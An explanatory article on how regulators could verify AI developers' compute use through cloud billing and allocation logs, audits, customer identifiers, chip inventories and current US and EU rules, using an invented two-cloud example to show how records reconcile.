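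Microsoft said that its investment in OpenAI had reduced its net income by $3.1 billion in the quarter to September 2025. Journalists divided this by Microsoft's stake of about 27% and concluded that OpenAI had lost about $11.5 billion in three months. Both inputs are questionable. The $3.1 billion was after tax, and at a tax rate of 21% the amount before tax would be about $3.9 billion. Microsoft announced the 27% stake after the quarter had ended, and said it had held 32.5% before OpenAI's recent funding rounds. Dividing the pre-tax amount by 32.5% gives a loss of about $12.1 billion, and dividing it by 27% gives about $14.5 billion.

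Still, the method shows that OpenAI's loss was very large, which the company had not announced itself. The step from the loss to compute is what fails. A loss is revenue minus every kind of cost, so many different amounts of compute are consistent with it. Take two developers that each have $10 billion of revenue and lose $8 billion:

| | First developer | Second developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $10 billion |
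| Compute | $12 billion | $7 billion |
| All other costs | $6 billion | $11 billion |
| Loss | $8 billion | $8 billion |
| Investor's share at 25% | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Chip-hours at $2 | 6 billion | 3.5 billion |

An investor that owned a quarter of either company would record the same $2 billion, so its accounts would not show that the first developer bought 2.5 billion more chip-hours than the second.

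Some of the loss may not come from spending. The Information reported that OpenAI lost $13.5 billion in the first half of 2025, and that more than half of this came from revaluing investors' rights to convert their funding into shares. Anthropic's notes produced the same kind of charge in 2026. A verifier who knew OpenAI's revenue and staff costs, and assumed that the rest of the loss was compute, would have overestimated its compute spending by billions of dollars.

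The problem became obvious in the following quarter, to December 2025, when Microsoft's investment in OpenAI added $7.6 billion to Microsoft's net income. The gain came mainly from how Microsoft accounted for its new stake after OpenAI changed its corporate structure in October, and OpenAI had neither become profitable nor stopped running its chips.

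## Which records would close the gaps

Neither company's accounts contain a number of chip-hours, so every estimate based on them needs an assumed price. Cloud providers do have that number in their billing records. A few of their records, with some help from the developer's, would remove most of the obstacles:

| Obstacle | Record that removes it | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Credits and private discounts | Chip-hours drawn against the credit balance | Cloud provider |
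| Netting and set-off | Gross invoices, before either company deducts anything | Provider and developer |
| Minimum commitments | Logs of capacity delivered and capacity used | Provider |
| Resale and leasing | Name of the company that controls the workload | The last seller in the chain |
| Several clouds | One customer identifier that every provider uses | Nobody yet |
| Several kinds of chip | Chip model and number format for each block of hours | Provider for the model, developer for the format |

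A verifier with complete use logs would need the invoices only to check the logs.

The delivery log sets an upper limit on what the developer could have run, and the use log shows how much of that capacity the developer used. A verifier with only the use log would have to trust the provider's claim that the other chips were idle.

The common identifier is the hardest item to supply. Every cloud gives its customers account numbers, but Google can't identify a customer from an Amazon account number. Banks have partly solved this with the legal entity identifier, a 20-character code that a company keeps whichever bank it deals with. Cloud providers could ask for the same code. It would connect a developer's accounts at different clouds, and often those of its subsidiaries, but not those of a front company that hides its owner.

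### The compute provisioning audit

Avellar and Grunewald combine several of these records in a "compute provisioning audit". They designed it for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls. BIS might one day let foreign cloud providers buy American AI chips only if they limit how much computation they sell to non-US customers. The audit would check that limit in four steps:

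1. The provider collects its allocation logs, which record the chips it assigned to each customer, and its billing or usage records. It links both to the customer's identifier and adds measurements of utilisation or power where it has them.
2. It converts each customer's chip time into FLOP, much as in the billion-dollar example.
3. It adds up the customer's jobs and compares them with the chip-hours it billed.
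4. Twice a year, it reports each customer's total to BIS or an accredited auditor, with the supporting records.

The comparison in the third step can reveal more than arithmetic errors. If the provider billed for more hours than the jobs used, the customer may have paid for idle chips. If the jobs used more hours than the provider billed for, the customer may have received free computation, which would not appear in any payment record.

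Avellar and Grunewald rate the audit as novel, of medium effectiveness and relatively invasive. It is novel because nobody yet uses it to enforce export controls, although they think such use could start within about a year. Medium effectiveness means it gives meaningful assurance but a sophisticated actor could get around it. Relatively invasive means the verifier gets limited or remote access to a company's systems but does not continuously see its confidential operating data. The ratings are their own judgement, and they did not test the audit.

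Their effectiveness rating also applies to a different task. They had in mind state-linked buyers, shell companies and smugglers, whose identity is often the main unknown. A verifier checking Anthropic or OpenAI would know who the customer was, which makes the audit easier. But the verifier would have to account for a small remainder of a very large total, which is harder than checking whether a customer exceeded a limit.

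Reporting twice a year also leaves a developer time to finish a project unnoticed. At the utilisation and chip speed used earlier, 32,000 chips would perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 90 days, so a developer could start after one report and finish long before the next. The audit could still detect the extra computation afterwards, but too late to stop the project.

### Adding up reports from competing clouds

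A developer can stay below a limit by splitting its work among several clouds, so Avellar and Grunewald expect that the audit would need a platform on which providers share information. They model this on the financial industry, where banks exchange warning signs of fraud that no single bank could recognise from its own accounts.

Heim and colleagues are less worried about splitting. They argue that a new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much training compute as the last. If a government set its threshold just above the current generation, a developer would have to divide the next large run among more than ten providers to stay under it, and few providers have enough chips. This argument works for rules about very large training runs, but not for a rule about agents, whose trials are easy to split.

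Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that cloud providers verify the identity of customers whose compute use exceeds a high threshold, as banks do with account holders. They wanted providers to cooperate so that customers could not evade the threshold. Because sharing information among competitors could break antitrust law, they also asked the US government to explain how providers could do so legally.

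The antitrust problem is hard to design away. Suppose that Amazon and Google shared only a customer's combined total, not their separate figures. If the customer used no other clouds, Google could subtract its own figure from the total to learn exactly how much the customer bought from Amazon, then use that knowledge the next time it negotiated a price.

It would be safer for each provider to report to a regulator or auditor, who would add up the figures and share nothing with the providers. The regulator or auditor would then hold a list of how much computation every large AI developer used and where, and foreign intelligence services would want that list.

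### What a provider can measure without reading code

The audit does not require the provider to look at a customer's programs. Heim and colleagues sort the information a provider could use into four levels, leaving aside details such as names and addresses:

| Level | Examples | Does the provider collect it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | Type of machine, hours of use | Yes | Hardly, if at all |
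| Cluster | Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes, to keep the machines running | Yes, probably at a cost in speed |
| Machine | How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do | Yes, probably at a cost in speed |
| Workload | Code, data, training settings | No | The provider normally cannot inspect it |

Billing records are enough for a calculation that assumes a utilisation rate. Measurements from individual machines would replace that assumption. However, large customers sometimes rent "bare metal" machines, where they control all the software. This makes it harder for the provider to read the chips' internal counters, though it would still control the network and could measure power use.

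Providers also meter the data that enters and leaves a cluster, because they sometimes charge for it. Heim and colleagues suggest using these records to check whether machines elsewhere took part in a training run. If a developer exchanged terabytes between Amazon's and Google's clouds every few hours, each provider would see heavy traffic to the other. An auditor with both records could investigate whether two apparently separate workloads were one run. The method would miss most agent trials, because they only have to exchange text.

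A provider might use confidential computing to check details of a workload, such as its training data, without reading them. Security features in the chip could let the customer prove one fact about the workload without revealing the rest. Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that nobody had fully validated these techniques for this purpose in commercial use.

### One developer, two clouds

An invented developer rents the same kind of chip from two clouds, North and South, for half a year. North has bought $600 million of the developer's shares and paid in credits, which the developer can use at a private price of $1.76 per chip-hour. It uses $352 million of the credits. The developer has also promised to spend at least $500 million with South, at $2 per chip-hour, but it uses only $300 million of chip time there and pays the $200 million shortfall as a true-up.

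The developer declares workloads of 4.03 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which need 280 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation. A verifier could compare this with three kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | North | South | Total chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash payments, converted at $2 | 0 | 250 million | 250 million |
| Credits granted and minimum owed, converted at $2 | 300 million | 250 million | 550 million |
| Allocation logs | 200 million | 150 million | 350 million |

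An estimate based on the cash payments suggests that the developer declared more compute than it could have run, while one based on the credits and the minimum suggests that it left out almost half of its compute. It left out 70 million chip-hours, or about 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the logs.

Using the logs removes the errors caused by the contracts, because the discount, the unused credits and the true-up do not change the number of hours logged.

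The verifier still needs the common identifier. If the parent company signed the contract with North and a research subsidiary signed the one with South, North would report one customer that used 2.88 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and South would report a different customer that used 2.16 × 10²⁶. Each figure is below the 4.03 × 10²⁶ FLOP the developer declared, so neither report on its own would contradict the declaration.

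South's figure also depends on an assumed utilisation of 40%. If South measured 30% instead, its figure would fall to 1.62 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the unexplained compute would shrink from 1.0 × 10²⁶ to about 0.5 × 10²⁶. The verifier should also check whether South's counters include repeated operations, since the developer's declaration may exclude them.

Even with perfect measurements, the verifier would not know what the 70 million chip-hours were for. The developer might have trained a forbidden agent, run failed experiments, or forgotten to declare a permitted product. It could also have avoided the discrepancy by declaring another 70 million chip-hours of "general research".

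Avellar and Grunewald propose a separate check on what the compute is for. The customer states its intended use, and an auditor compares this with the customer's line of business. A biology laboratory with an unusually large demand for AI chips, for example, would attract attention. They rate this check as low in effectiveness, and it would be even weaker here, because an AI company has an obvious reason to run either a tool or an agent.

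### The provider as witness

The test assumed that both cloud providers reported truthfully, but the companies with the best records often have a stake in the developer's success. Google, for example, is Anthropic's investor, supplier, distributor and competitor.

These roles create different incentives. As an investor and seller, Google would lose money if a regulator shut down one of Anthropic's projects. As a competitor, it might gain, so a verifier could wonder whether Google had exaggerated a suspicious finding. Heim and colleagues worry more about the first incentive. They write that when a provider and a developer have close financial ties, both profit from fast progress and have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting".

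A minimum commitment would make such a lie easy. In the example, South supplied 150 million chip-hours and received a $200 million true-up. If South had instead reported 80 million chip-hours and a $340 million true-up, the developer's payment would still have been $500 million. The two clouds' reports would have added up to the 280 million chip-hours the developer declared, and no bank record would have contradicted them.

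An independent auditor could catch this by checking South's whole data centre instead of one customer's account. Every chip-hour must have been used by the developer, another customer or South itself, or been idle. The missing 70 million chip-hours equal about 16,000 chips running for the whole half-year. If South called them idle, its electricity use would be too high for that claim, since 16,000 working H100s need about 21 megawatts and idle ones need much less. If South assigned the hours to another customer, the auditor could ask that customer to confirm them, as financial auditors do with unpaid bills.

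The accredited auditors that Avellar and Grunewald have in mind do not exist yet, and they would have to do more than read documents. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. The prosecutors allege that the group used dummy servers with copied serial-number labels to deceive inspectors who had come to see the hardware in person, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Falsifying a log would be easier than setting up dummy servers.

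Providers can check one another only where their records overlap. When a specialist cloud leases chips to Microsoft, both companies should record the same hours, so a false entry by one would conflict with the other's log. This check works best when one provider resells another's compute and worst when a developer deals directly with several clouds.

Legal penalties would make lying riskier for the people who sign the reports. Chief executives and finance chiefs of companies listed in the United States must already personally certify their financial reports, and a law could require the same for reports of chip-hours. But a penalty deters only if somebody is likely to discover the lie. If the chance of discovery were one in five, the fine would have to exceed five times the profit from lying to make lying unprofitable on average.

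Employees could raise that chance. Baker and colleagues' list of people who would probably know about a violation includes the staff who manage computing clusters and, for hidden data centres, finance and procurement staff. Programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers need no new technology, but their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are. Rewards could also encourage false accusations unless the verifier pays only for information it can confirm.

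### Secrecy, privacy and cost

A chip-hour report is less sensitive than a contract in one respect, because the verifier does not need the price. But it still shows how much computation a developer has and how fast the total is growing, which competitors and investors would like to know. A regulator that collected these reports would presumably have to be as discreet with them as the FTC was with the contracts it obtained.

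Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could keep the measurements to themselves and report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This would protect honest customers better than routine reports to a government. But a provider with shares in the developer would decide what counted as suspicious. For closely connected companies, routine reports to an independent auditor seem safer.

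A company's total chip-hours raise fewer privacy concerns than more detailed measurements do. Heim and colleagues warn that some data about individual machines could reveal details of a customer's work. Identity checks also involve personal information about directors and owners, and European courts have twice struck down agreements for sending personal data to the United States. Heim and colleagues suggest, among other things, that American providers report a foreign customer to the government of the customer's own country if that country is an ally.

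The basic data should be cheap to obtain because providers already collect it. Most of the cost would come from matching records, employing auditors and investigating discrepancies. Avellar and Grunewald assess costs only qualitatively and give no estimate for the audit. They describe BIS as underfunded and reliant on outdated technology, and doubt that the $450 million the Trump administration has requested for BIS's 2027 budget would fully solve these problems.

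A high threshold would keep the number of customers small. Small providers might still struggle with the fixed cost of compliance, and Heim and colleagues caution that this could strengthen the largest cloud companies. These companies are also the most likely to own part of an AI developer.

### Chips outside any cloud

A developer that runs its own data centre would be reporting on itself, so Heim and colleagues suggest whistleblower schemes or direct inspections. They also insist that a company should not escape the rules by calling its computation internal.

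A count of the developer's chips would at least set an upper limit on how much computing it could have done. If inspectors found 20,000 chips at a site, the developer could not have used more than 87 million chip-hours there in half a year. The United States already has a somewhat similar programme. Certain foreign data centres can get advance approval to receive American chips, and in return, Avellar and Grunewald report, they must keep inventory logs and submit reports twice a year.

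Inspectors can count only the chips they know about. Satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, but may miss smaller ones. In half a year, 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation could perform about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Financial records are more useful than cloud logs for finding such chips. At the illustrative price of $25,000 per chip used earlier, the chips alone would cost $250 million, and the developer would have to hide that purchase from anyone who could read its ledger.

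Some methods would not rely on financial records. Baker and colleagues propose putting electricity meters on servers to count the hours chips are active, although power use alone does not reveal how many operations they perform. The verifier could then test the developer's declaration by repeating parts of the work. For a training run, this means taking two neighbouring saved versions of the model, rerunning the declared training from the earlier one and checking that the result matches the later one. This could expose a developer that invented "general research" to cover a secret project, though the developer might still claim to have run a real experiment more often than it did. The verifier would also need a computer that both sides trusted with the developer's model, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Only three of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed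 include rerunning declared work. Baker and colleagues say that many of the necessary technologies do not exist yet or have not faced serious attempts to defeat them.

### What the law requires now

US securities law produces most of the public evidence about Anthropic's compute. It requires companies that sell shares to the public to disclose their finances, important contracts and major commitments. These rules exist to protect investors, so they require figures in dollars. No general rule requires developers to report chip-hours or cloud providers to report them for each customer. A private company such as OpenAI does not have to publish annual accounts.

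US export law covers chips more closely than their use through the cloud. According to Avellar and Grunewald, export regulations did not directly control cloud access as of July 2026. But BIS could attach cloud restrictions to a chip export licence. Americans may also already need a licence to help certain foreign entities train AI models if they know the work will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

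The Remote Access Security Act, which Congress was still considering in July 2026, would give BIS clearer authority over foreign access to advanced chips through the cloud. Even if the bill passed, BIS would have to write further rules before any provider had to hand over usage logs. The bill is also not aimed at American developers that use American clouds.

A rule that the US Department of Commerce proposed in January 2024 would go further, requiring American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those that train very large AI models. It would not cover American customers. The department does not appear to have made the rule final, and President Trump revoked the executive order behind the training-report requirement in January 2025.

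The European Union comes closest to requiring a declaration of compute. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to document the training time and the computation used for training, for example in FLOP, and to give this information to the EU's AI Office on request. Developers must also notify the European Commission when a model reaches 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026.

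This documentation would supply part of the declared side of a reconciliation, but it comes from the developer, covers one model at a time and leaves out most of the computation used to serve customers. It also applies to models that a developer places on the European market, so a company that kept a forbidden agent in-house would probably not have to document it.
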